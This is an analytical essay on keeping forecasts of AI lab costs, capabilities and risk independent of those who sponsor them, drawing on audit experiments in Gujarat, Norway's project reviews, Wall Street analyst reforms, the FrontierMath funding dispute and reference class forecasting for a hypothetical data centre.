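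The researchers and the state regulator randomly chose about half of 473 factories to be audited under new terms for two years. Each of these factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

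Under the old terms, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The gap was widest for particles in chimney smoke, where auditors reported 7 percent of factories over the limit, but 59 percent were over it when measured on repeat visits. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

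About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new terms than in the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

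Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at the factories under the new terms than at the others, so better auditors replacing worse ones cannot explain the improvement. A regulator that had fired every auditor with a bad record would have dismissed firms capable of honest work.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new terms, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few factories to test each term separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A central fund, for instance, would achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. There is weaker evidence for two of the individual terms. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new terms when the accuracy bonus began, though something else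 could have changed then. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at their ordinary clients, apparently because they now expected that a repeat visit was possible there too.

An AI lab could copy the whole package of rules and checks for test results, since a second team can rerun a test within days. It could copy most of the package for cost estimates, although the bills that determine the bonus would take months or years to arrive. Nobody can repeat the measurement behind an estimate that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. For that kind of forecast, the lab could copy only the rules on appointment and payment, and the experiment does not show how well those rules work without the checks.

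### Who appoints

There are legitimate reasons to let the sponsor appoint the forecaster. The sponsor knows the project, can recognise competence in its own field and can choose someone it trusts with secrets. The usual problem is that a reputation for leniency attracts clients, as it did for auditors in Gujarat. Clients don't have to ask for a false figure if they can see in advance which auditors tend to supply one.

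A random draw removes that reward. According to J-PAL, software in Gujarat has randomly assigned auditors to factories since 2015, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) also require random assignment and exclude auditors with family, business or financial ties to the project. But the rules also allow auditors to perform audits assigned by the project's own developer. If developers can use that route for audits the law requires, they can again choose their own auditors.

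Evidence from Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of the draw. Mayors there used to choose the auditors of their own towns' accounts, until a reform had auditors assigned at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns under the new system ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly by raising more tax, and that the improvement lasted. It was largest where the risk of a captured auditor had been highest, as one would expect if independence caused it. The effect also grew with the auditor's expertise, so a draw that ignores skill may lose some of the benefit by replacing a biased expert with an unbiased novice.

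### Norway's reviewers

Norway's finance ministry, which usually has no project of its own to promote, hires a small group of consultants in advance. *The State project model* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2025) requires two outside reviews of large state investments. The threshold is 1 billion kroner for most projects and 300 million for digital ones. The first review comes before the cabinet chooses a concept, such as a bridge instead of a tunnel, and the second comes before parliament votes on the funding.

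Seven consortia hold the current agreement, according to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology's *The State Project Model for large investment projects*. In its tender notice, *Framework agreement* (2023), the Norwegian Ministry of Finance asked each bidder for at least 15 staff experienced in appraising concepts and at least 15 experienced in estimating, planning or managing projects. Bidders also had to describe their most relevant jobs of the past three years. These conditions exclude inexperienced bidders, but they also mean that every reviewer has recently earned money from this kind of work, much of which comes from the bodies that propose projects.

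The ministry sponsoring a project keeps some influence over its review. It commissions the review jointly with the finance ministry and decides when its own papers are ready. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Bilag til Rammeavtale om kvalitetssikring*, the annex to the consultants' contract, also makes the sponsoring ministry financially responsible for the assignment. On a strict definition, these forecasts are not independent. Having the finance ministry as a second client protects them, because a consultant who approves a weak estimate risks losing the goodwill of the ministry that awards the whole agreement.

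The method uses a risk analysis to produce two cost estimates. The P50 estimate, which the project has an even chance of staying within, becomes the target for the agency that builds it. Parliament normally approves a larger total budget, set at P85, the amount with an 85 percent chance of being enough. The government reduces that figure by the value of features the project could drop if money ran short.

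*Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) compared the final cost of 111 Norwegian projects with the budgets parliament had approved. On average, the projects finished 5 percent under budget and ten months late, and three in four cost less than their budgets. But the approved budget contains a reserve, so finishing below it is easier than matching an estimate. If the P85 figures were right, about 85 percent of projects should have stayed within them, not 75 percent. Subtracting optional features may explain part of the difference.

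The P50 targets give a fairer test. Concept's *State of Norwegian Projects 2025* (2025), from the NTNU research programme that follows the scheme, reports an average overrun of 4.4 percent among 94 projects, with 41 percent finishing below target. Undated NTNU slides on road projects put 57 percent above P50 and 35 percent above P85, where accurate estimates would give 50 and 15. The road forecasts were nearly right in the middle, but costs exceeded P85 more than twice as often as they should have. This error would matter to a lab because safety decisions depend more on the bad end of the range than on the middle.

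Even so, an average overrun of 4.4 percent is small next to the 24 percent that Flyvbjerg and Bester found for roads, the lowest figure among their eight project types. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the outside reviewers. Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, credit external review together with better estimating methods, and Norway set up no comparison group of unreviewed projects.

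The record against budget also leaves out cost increases before parliament voted. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's presentation *Norwegian state project model* describes rising costs in early planning as a challenge. A project could double in price between the choice of concept and the final budget, and still count as a success if it finished on budget. In 2017 the ministry responded by fixing a P50 target at the earlier stage. A lab that brought in an outsider only when a training run was ready to start would have the same problem, because the team would already have designed the run, reserved the chips and promised the model to customers.

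### Who pays, and how much

When the sponsor pays for each job, the party that wants approval bears the cost, which seems fair, and no public money is needed. But the forecaster then depends on the sponsor for the next fee. Credit rating agencies work this way when the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

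When the users of a forecast pay for it, this changes the stake but doesn't always remove it, because an investor who already owns shares in a lab gains from good news. Forecasts also leak, and if one investor pays for a careful estimate that ten others read, each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

A central pool avoids both difficulties. Every lab could pay a fixed levy into a fund, which would pay the forecaster the same amount whatever the forecast. Somebody still has to set the fee, and if it is too low, even an honest forecaster will do poor work. In Gujarat the higher payment exceeded the old price by 21,000 rupees, but the researchers put the extra cost of measuring properly at about 26,000. India's 2025 rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, so randomly assigned auditors there could still be paid too little to carry out their audits.

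Donors and governments can also pay the forecaster. A foundation doesn't profit from a model's launch, but it may have a cause, and a forecaster who hopes for another grant may feel pressure to support that cause. Governments have fewer expectations about a particular model, but ministers who want a lab to build its next office in their country may not welcome an alarming report about its products.

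The forecaster's fee should be due even if the project is cancelled, no matter who pays it. An engineer who earns 50,000 dollars for estimating the cost of a data centre and another 200,000 for supervising its construction has a stake in the project going ahead, even if the fee for the estimate is flat.

### How long, and who may dismiss

Short renewable terms let an appointer drop a poor forecaster quickly, but they also let a displeased appointer drop a good one without giving a reason. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve on such terms. Norway's reviewers also have a short agreement, lasting two years, which the finance ministry may extend once for up to two more. But seven consortia serve many ministries, so no single sponsor can end the arrangement.

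Long terms make a forecaster harder to punish and allow time to see how forecasts turn out. But a forecaster who has worked beside the same launch team for six years may find it hard to tell friends that their project is unsafe. Mandatory rotation is the usual remedy, but it works only if the forecaster does not depend on the next client's approval either. In Gujarat, auditors had to leave a factory after three years, but a reputation for leniency helped them get work at other factories.

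The threat of dismissal did little in Gujarat because the regulator thought the audits worthless and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so it seldom had grounds to strike anybody off. The threat disciplines forecasters only if someone checks their work. The sponsor also should not control dismissals. In Britain, for example, the chancellor can remove the head of the official budget forecaster only with the consent of a parliamentary committee. But someone must be able to remove a forecaster for laziness or incompetence. The contract therefore needs to list the grounds for dismissal, including misconduct and undelivered work but not a single wrong forecast.

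### Barring later work: Wall Street's analysts

A forecaster paid a flat fee can still hope for a later reward. Consultants who review a bridge, for example, could later bid to manage its construction. A ban on working for the project under review prevents this, but the consultants may still hope for a contract from the same agency on another bridge. India's 2025 rules deal with past work instead. They forbid an auditor to audit any project for which it wrote the environmental impact assessment, since it would be reviewing its own work.

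The largest attempt to cut such a link inside companies began on Wall Street. Analysts at investment banks published advice on which shares to buy, while their colleagues sought fees for arranging the same companies' share sales and mergers. Favorable recommendations helped win that business. *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement* (Stempel, 2025) describes the resulting 1.5 billion dollar settlement between US authorities and 12 banks in 2003 and 2004.

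The settlement left the analysts in their jobs but changed the terms they worked under. Banks could no longer tie analysts' pay to investment banking revenue or let bankers decide which companies the analysts covered. According to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the terms also included information barriers, standard disclosures and money for independent research. For five years the banks had to pay for research from outside firms and supply it to customers, but a consultant acceptable to the regulators selected the firms.

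*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative after the settlement. A bank's business ties to a company no longer made an optimistic recommendation more likely, though analysts with such ties remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations overall became less informative, partly because neutral and negative ones became more common and were less informative than before. New industry rules took effect at nearly the same time, and share prices had just collapsed, so the settlement alone may not explain these changes.

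Comparing banks with research firms that had no banking business also gives a mixed result. *Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) covers recommendations from 1996 to mid-2003. Shares that the independent firms recommended buying beat the banks' choices by almost 8 percentage points a year, but the banks did better by about 4.5 points on recommendations to hold or sell. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the banks' analysts knew more but made their recommendations too favourable, so that their negative recommendations, which went against their employer's interest, were informative.

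The barriers lasted about two decades. In June 2025 two of the banks asked a judge to release them from restrictions they called "onerous", and others followed. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) reports the banks' argument that the restrictions, including a firewall between analysts and bankers, were no longer necessary. In December the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, consented, subject to court approval. Its notice, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, points out that the original judgments allowed newer rules to replace the restrictions.

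Robert Cook defends the decision in *Time to Move On*, arguing that regulation of share research has changed since the scandal. He runs FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, whose Rule 2241 now governs the analysts, so he is vouching partly for his own organisation's work. He may well be right. But the banks needed a regulator and a judge to remove their barriers, whereas a lab that separates its forecasters from its launch team by internal policy can reverse that policy quickly on its own.

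### Staff who bet on their own company

Some companies have tried to get honest forecasts from employees who do have a stake by letting them bet. In a company prediction market, staff trade contracts that pay out if, say, a product ships by June. The price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. An engineer who expects a delay can profit by betting on one, without contradicting a manager in a meeting.

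*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company. At all three, the markets improved on the forecasts of company experts, reducing mean squared error by up to 25 percent. A 25 percent reduction in squared error makes the typical miss about 13 percent smaller, which is a useful but modest improvement.

Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about Google. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) found that new hires were the most optimistic, and that the bias grew on days when the company's shares were rising. Neither finding proves that owning shares caused the optimism, since good news also cheers people who own no shares. The bias shrank over time as experienced and successful traders bet against it. A young lab that doubles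 its staff every year would have a constant supply of optimistic new hires and few experienced traders to correct them. Its staff may also have far more money in the company's shares than they could win in an internal market.

Markets of this kind suit questions about dates, costs and test scores, which resolve soon and often. They can cheaply supplement an outside forecast but cannot replace it, because the traders gain from approval and the company can close the market whenever the price becomes embarrassing.

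### Why disclosure is not enough

Institutions often disclose a conflict of interest rather than remove it, because disclosure is easy and lets everyone keep their job. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close.

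Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about 16 dollars on average. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about 20 dollars if the guesser did not know about this incentive, and about 24 dollars if the guesser did. The guessers allowed for the conflict, but not enough. Their own guesses averaged about 14 dollars when advisers were paid for accuracy, 17 when the conflict was hidden and 18 when it was disclosed, so guesses were slightly higher with the disclosure that was supposed to protect the guessers than without it.

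The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and may inflate the figure to offset the discount they expect. Guessers find it hard to ignore a number after reading it, and have no way to know how much to subtract.

The coin-jar experiment was far removed from a risk report, since its participants played for small sums, had no reputation to protect and could not consult a second adviser. In the later experiments reported in *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose the conflict turned it down more often. A disclosure requirement thus seems most useful before the forecaster takes the money. A lab employee whose pay already includes shares has no such choice, and disclosing those shares in the report does not show readers how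 far to adjust the estimate.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute over undisclosed funding also arose in AI research in January 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, had released FrontierMath in November 2024. Dozens of mathematicians wrote its very hard, unpublished problems to test AI models. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

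A contractor for Epoch then complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them.

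Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. That score is a poor comparison with OpenAI's higher December result, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on an earlier set of problems.

The appointment was the mistake, because the company with the most to gain from a high score paid for the test, owned most of it, ran it on its own model and controlled when the public learned of the arrangement. Prompt disclosure would have been fair to the mathematicians, some of whom might have declined to take part, but readers still would not have known whether the true figure was 25 percent or 15 percent.

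The 50 held-back solutions are a better remedy because they work like the repeat visits in Gujarat, but so small a set gives a fairly imprecise measurement. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems will usually score between 13 and 37 percent on a random 50. The held-back set could therefore expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it could easily miss a boost of five percentage points.

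Evaluators fund their work in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, relies on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though labs have given it free model access and computing credits. Epoch has combined grants with commissioned projects, including FrontierMath. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as a government taskforce with 100 million pounds. Commercial security firms such as Irregular sell testing directly to the labs, which puts them closest to the position of Gujarat's auditors before the experiment.

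These arrangements differ less than their funding sources suggest, because evaluators also depend on the labs for access to unreleased models. An evaluator without access has little to report and soon loses staff and donors to those who have it. None of these organisations is funded from a pool to which all labs must contribute, and even with such a pool, the labs would still decide who gets access unless the funding came with a right to it.

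### An appointment for one lab

Suppose a lab plans four major launches a year and wants forecasts of cost, capability and risk that its launch team cannot influence. It could let an outside trustee, such as a foundation with no investments in AI, appoint the forecasters. The lab would pay the trustee a fixed sum each year and commit to the payments three years ahead, so that it could not cut the next one in response to an unwelcome report. The agreement would require the lab to give every forecaster the same access as its own risk staff from the day a team proposes a project.

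The trustee would keep a register of qualified people and test their skills before admitting them. For each project, it would draw a team at random from those with the right expertise. The lab could object to a person only over a conflict of interest or a security problem, and the trustee would rule on the objection. Members would serve a single four-year term. Only the trustee could dismiss them, for misconduct or failing to deliver work, and it would publish its reasons.

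Team members would receive a flat fee, even if the project were cancelled. They could hold no shares in the lab, its competitors or its main suppliers, and could take no job or contract from any of them for two years after leaving. Since that restriction costs a skilled person a lot of income, the trustee would pay part of a salary during those two years. A different team would rerun one test in five without notice, and part of the fee would depend on how closely the results agreed. The lab's own experts would still write estimates, but the outside team would finish its own before reading them, to avoid anchoring on the lab's numbers.

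The weakest point is the supply of qualified forecasters. Judging whether a new model could break into a hospital's network takes recent experience with such models, and most people who have it work for a lab, used to work for one or hope to. Others work for organisations whose donors hold strong views on AI risk. Suppose 60 people could do the job well and the trustee's rules leave 12, enough for three teams of four. With four launches a year, the lab would meet at least one team twice, and after a year or two it would know the habits of all 12, so the draw would conceal very little. The ban on later work would shrink the pool further, because the best candidates have the most to lose by accepting it.

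Relaxing the conflict rules would put people with a stake back on the register, and an easier skill test would admit people whom a lab's engineers could easily mislead. The Italian evidence suggests that independent auditors achieve less when they know less. The trustee could ease the shortage by letting people with ties answer technical questions while others make the estimate, and by training specialists from neighbouring fields such as network security. It would hardly need to do this for data-centre costs, since thousands of construction estimators have never worked for an AI company. The shortage is most severe for dangerous capabilities, where outsiders also find it hardest to check the lab's own estimate.

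## Estimating cost from the record of past projects

Reference class forecasting reduces an outsider's need for inside knowledge, because it starts with the team's own cost estimate and corrects it using the record of similar projects. Flyvbjerg's 2012 article applies the method to a real passenger forecast for a multibillion-dollar railway, which he calls the A-Train to keep it anonymous. A private company was to build and run the line with government backing. The sponsors wanted one investor to commit hundreds of millions of dollars and bear much of the loss if too few passengers came, so the investor ordered a review of the forecast. The review dealt with passenger numbers, but the method's eight steps also work for costs.

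### Eight steps on a railway forecast

The reviewer first records what the sponsors predicted and how sure they were. The A-Train's sponsors expected 14.1 million passengers in the first year and 17.7 million ten years later. They put the chance of a shortfall of 15 percent or more at 5 percent. On a normal curve, the lowest 5 percent of outcomes are at least 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the sponsors were assuming a standard deviation of 15 / 1.645, or about 9 percent.

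Step two is to choose a benchmark, which determines most of the result. A perfect forecast would make a poor benchmark because it doesn't show how often forecasters miss or by how much. Flyvbjerg started with 62 finished rail projects with comparable technology and regulation, and dropped one outlier that might have been a measurement error. For each of the other 61, he divided actual first-year passengers by the forecast. The average ratio was 0.59 and the median 0.51. A quarter of the lines attracted 35 percent of their forecast or less, and only a quarter attracted more than 78 percent.

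In step three, the reviewer compares the forecast with this record. Among the 61 lines, 80 percent had fallen short by 15 percent or more, which is 16 times the risk the sponsors had stated. The sponsors' pessimistic case, about 12 million passengers, would have been better than most railways achieve.

The sponsors also predicted that ridership would grow from 60 percent of the forecast in the first year to 100 percent in the fifth. On 11 earlier lines with yearly figures, traffic averaged 41 percent of the forecast in the first year and 55 percent in the fifth. Flyvbjerg does not explain how the sponsors' predicted growth fits with their forecast of 14.1 million passengers. If the 60 percent applies to that number, they expected about 8.5 million passengers in the first year, and their forecast was too optimistic mainly about the years that followed.

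Step four is to check the forecaster's record. The A-Train's forecaster, a large international consultancy, listed more than 20 similar forecasts as credentials but gave no results. Flyvbjerg had data on two of them. One overestimated first-year passengers by 500 percent, so only one in six of the predicted passengers turned up, and the other overestimated them by 175 percent. The second project went bankrupt, and a national audit office called its passenger forecasts "grossly overestimated". Two cases out of more than 20 are not a fair sample, especially when one of them became a national scandal, but the forecaster could have corrected the impression by releasing the other results.

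The reviewer turns to the details of the case only in step five. The A-Train would serve thinly populated suburbs, and its airport branch would supply 35 to 42 percent of revenue from 10 to 14 percent of passengers. Four earlier forecasts for airport lines had been 147 percent too high on average. These details all suggested a larger shortfall than usual, but Flyvbjerg did not estimate how much larger. Setting the benchmark before considering the details makes the reviewer less likely to disregard the record of past projects in favor of a good story about this one.

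In step six, multiplying the sponsors' forecast of 14.1 million passengers by 0.59 gives an estimate of 8.3 million, with an 80 percent chance that the actual number falls between 3.2 and 14.2 million. The sponsors' forecast is near the top of that range, so it had roughly one chance in ten of being reached. The 8.3 million is an average, raised by a few unusually successful lines. An investor who wanted a figure as likely to be too high as too low would use the median ratio, which gives about 7.2 million.

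### The forecaster's two replies

In step seven, the forecaster can respond, and this one made two arguments. The first was that forecasts had become more accurate since the mid-1990s as private investors funded more projects. The five privately funded lines from that period in Flyvbjerg's data attracted an average of 30 percent of their forecast passengers, compared with 62 percent for 56 public lines.

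Given the spread in the whole record, the average of five randomly chosen lines would typically differ from the overall average by about 15 percentage points. The gap of 32 points is about twice that, which would be suggestive if the five cases were independent, but two of them were the A-Train forecaster's own failures. The comparison therefore cannot establish that private funding makes forecasts worse, though it doesn't support the claim that private funding makes them better. Flyvbjerg also cites a larger study of toll roads by the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which found more inflated forecasts on private roads than on public ones. Private sponsors have to attract investors, and investors make forecasts more accurate only if they check them before paying.

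The forecaster's second argument was that the A-Train was unique and should not be compared with other railways. Flyvbjerg answered that projects can differ physically and still share a pattern of errors, which is all that a statistical correction requires. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) defines uniqueness bias as the tendency to see one's own project as more singular than it is. It cites research on IT projects in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others. The belief may not have caused the poor results, since truly unusual projects are also harder to manage. Either way, calling a project unique is no reason to expect a smaller error.

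In the last step, Flyvbjerg concluded that the forecast was probably at least 69 percent too high, and the investor refused to invest. His article does not report whether anybody built the line or how many people rode it, so the case shows how the procedure works but not whether its result was accurate. He called for a statistical study of whether projects reviewed this way get more accurate estimates.

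### From past errors to a budget

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains how to set a budget from the same kind of record that the A-Train review used to judge somebody else's forecast. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. Let b be the sponsor's estimate, and let u, which planners call the uplift, be the overrun that 80 percent of past projects stayed within. The P80 budget is then b × (1 + u). In Britain's 2004 guidance, the uplift for roads was 15 percent at P50 and 32 percent at P80. For rail, it was 40 percent at P50 and 57 percent at P80.

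The first recorded use was on a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter, a company owned by the city council, estimated a base cost of 255 million pounds and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about 320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. Arup thought the estimate had been rigorously prepared, with a database of costs and comparisons to other tram schemes, but when it applied the rail uplifts to the base cost, it still got higher totals of 357 million pounds at P50 and 400 million at P80. Arup added that even its own figures were probably low, because the uplifts assumed a plan at a later stage than this one.

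A team that wants a smaller uplift has to show that it estimates better than the teams in the record, because otherwise every sponsor would claim that its project is an exception.

Flyvbjerg recommends P50 budgets for investors with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. This underfunds the portfolio if a few projects go very badly. For bridges and tunnels, the P50 uplift was 23 percent, but Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, gives an average overrun of 33.8 percent. An investor who funded a hundred bridges at P50 would spend about 9 percent more than the total budget. That investor needs to budget for the average overrun, since the median does not reflect how large the worst overruns are.

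Builders tend to spend a reserve simply because it exists, so generous budgets can also raise costs. To limit this, Flyvbjerg proposes tight contracts and continued cost control. Norway's P50 targets for building agencies serve the same purpose.

### A 10-billion-dollar data centre

Suppose a lab's infrastructure team proposes a data centre for 10 billion dollars, and ten earlier data centres had overruns of –5, 0, 4, 8, 12, 18, 25, 35, 60 and 110 percent. These overruns are invented because owners seldom publish both the approved budget and the final bill.

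Half of these projects stayed within 12 percent of their estimates, which makes the P50 budget 11.2 billion dollars. Eight of the ten stayed within 35 percent, so the P80 budget is 13.5 billion. The average overrun is about 27 percent, so a company planning a long series of such sites should set aside 12.7 billion for each.

Ten past projects are too few to show that the P80 budget has exactly an 80 percent chance of being enough. If the new data centre resembles those ten, it is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in a ranking of all the projects by overrun. In three of those places, its overrun would exceed the 35 percent used to set the P80 budget, so the chance of exceeding 13.5 billion dollars is 3/11, or about 27 percent. Using more projects would make the percentile more reliable, but the forecaster may have to include less similar ones.

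Large IT projects are one candidate, since a data centre is full of computers. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a *strategy+business* review of a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that 18 percent of IT projects run more than 50 percent over budget, and that those projects average 447 percent over. The P80 overrun must then be just under 50 percent, which makes the P80 budget for the data centre just under 15 billion dollars.

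That budget is only slightly higher than the one from the invented record, but costs can exceed it by far more. Even if the other 82 percent of IT projects finished exactly on budget, the average overrun would be 0.18 × 447, or about 80 percent. That would bring the average bill to 18 billion dollars, more than the P80 budget. A lab with a P80 budget would still have a one-in-five chance of overspending, possibly by enough to bankrupt it.

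Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* that the overruns of 5,392 IT projects follow a power law. Under a power law, the share of projects with an overrun above x is proportional to x^(–α), where α is a constant, so doubling x always divides that share by the same factor. The share falls much faster on a normal curve, and a manager who assumes one will treat a 400 percent overrun as practically impossible. The researchers' explanation is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause faults in others. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce large overruns.

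Those 5,392 projects cost 56.5 billion dollars in total, or about 10 million each on average. The proposed data centre is roughly a thousand times larger, so few projects in the class resemble it.

Power plants are another possible reference class, because some labs' partners now build their own. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that about 80 percent of nuclear projects finished within an overrun of 200 to 300 percent. Using nuclear projects as the class would raise the P80 budget to between 30 and 40 billion dollars. Nuclear construction is an extreme case, and a lab that buys electricity from the grid has little reason to use it for comparison.

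Changing the reference class moves the P80 budget from 13.5 billion dollars to as much as 40 billion, far more than any refinement of the arithmetic would. Because a sponsor could use the choice of class to get the budget they want, the independent forecaster should fix the class before anyone calculates the result, and should show the decision maker what budgets the rejected classes would have given.

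Separating the cost of hardware from the other costs makes this choice easier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of 44 billion dollars per gigawatt of server power, with 30 billion for IT hardware and 14 billion for everything else. In the same proportions, the 10-billion-dollar site would need 6.8 billion for hardware and 3.2 billion for buildings, cooling, power equipment and land. If a contract fixes the price of the hardware and the rest goes 50 percent over budget, the total comes to 11.6 billion. The forecaster can then use a construction record for the part that builders control and examine the hardware contract separately.

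The cost of delay needs its own estimate. On transport projects, Flyvbjerg found that each year of delay after the decision to build added 4.64 percentage points to the cost overrun, which would be 464 million dollars on a 10-billion-dollar project. A late data centre could lose more than that if its chips have already arrived, because they go out of date before they are used.

### Who forecasts AI costs now

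Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, estimated capital spending by the 14 largest listed data-centre operators at close to 750 billion dollars for 2026, up from a little under 450 billion in 2025.

Estimates of the cost of data center capacity differ widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that analysts at the broker Bernstein estimated 35 billion dollars per gigawatt, while the chip maker Nvidia had said 50 to 60 billion. Bernstein suggested that Nvidia was thinking of later generations of chips. Epoch AI's own figure falls from 44 billion to about 30 billion if the gigawatt includes power for cooling and other overheads as well as for the servers. An independent forecaster would have to establish what each estimate includes before judging which is optimistic.

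Developers also announce compute commitments, which are promises to buy or rent computing power. A commitment shows what a company has agreed to pay for, but not what the site will cost to finish or whether the company will need all of it. OpenAI discussed expanding its site in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts with Crusoe, the company building it. According to the newsletter PowerStack, the talks failed because of financing disputes and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of its demand. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Microsoft later took the extra capacity. Crusoe found another customer, but a builder might not if several labs cut their forecasts at once.

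The companies building data centres increasingly depend on lenders, who have money to lose. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. *Morningstar's BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that large cloud companies would issue more than 305 billion dollars of AI-related bonds that year. *EconoTimes' Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports the Bank's broader figure of slightly more than 4 trillion dollars, which adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities to the debt these companies have already issued.

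The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and made trouble in one place more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a lab that spends the money on the maker's chips. The chip maker's sales forecast and the lab's spending forecast then depend on the same assumption, so a lender who consults both does not get two independent opinions. The Bank also linked swings in asset prices to uncertainty about how fast data centres will be built and how much AI will earn. These warnings are about the financial system, so a lender would still need a separate forecast for any particular site.

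### How one completion date moved

Satellite images let outsiders check construction dates without the builder's cooperation. Epoch AI combines these images with permits and company statements to track large data centres. In November 2025 it projected that the Abilene data centre would reach 1 gigawatt of total facility power in July 2026.

By April 2026 the projection had started to slip. *Epoch AI's OpenAI Stargate*, a review of the project's US sites, initially put Abilene's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts and its completion in the third quarter. Then Oracle, which owns the chips there, announced that 200 megawatts were in operation. Epoch AI's *Changelog* converts that to about 0.3 gigawatts for the whole facility. On April 22, Epoch AI changed its estimated opening date for the last two buildings from July to November. The corrected version of the review gives 0.3 gigawatts and completion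 in the fourth quarter.

On September 10, Oracle reported that six of the eight buildings were ready, or about 0.9 of the planned 1.2 gigawatts. *Epoch AI's OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two opened around November 1. If so, the site took 12 months from the date of the original projection to reach 1 gigawatt, 50 percent longer than the eight months Epoch AI had expected.

Even the November date is uncertain. Epoch AI judged that Building 8 in March looked roughly like Building 3 had the previous September, seven months before Building 3 opened in April. This is an outside view with a reference class of one building. Elsewhere in the same record, Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 opened in late May, which would make the gap eight months and put Building 8's opening in late November. Cleanview found that Building 3 was still not online in June, which would push the date later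 still.

Epoch AI had no obvious stake in an early opening, so its error shows that independent forecasters can still be too optimistic. It may have erred because it used permits and company statements, which contain the builders' own schedules. A forecaster who relies on those schedules can repeat the builders' optimism. According to Cleanview, the permits for the third and fourth buildings listed March 2026 as the completion date.

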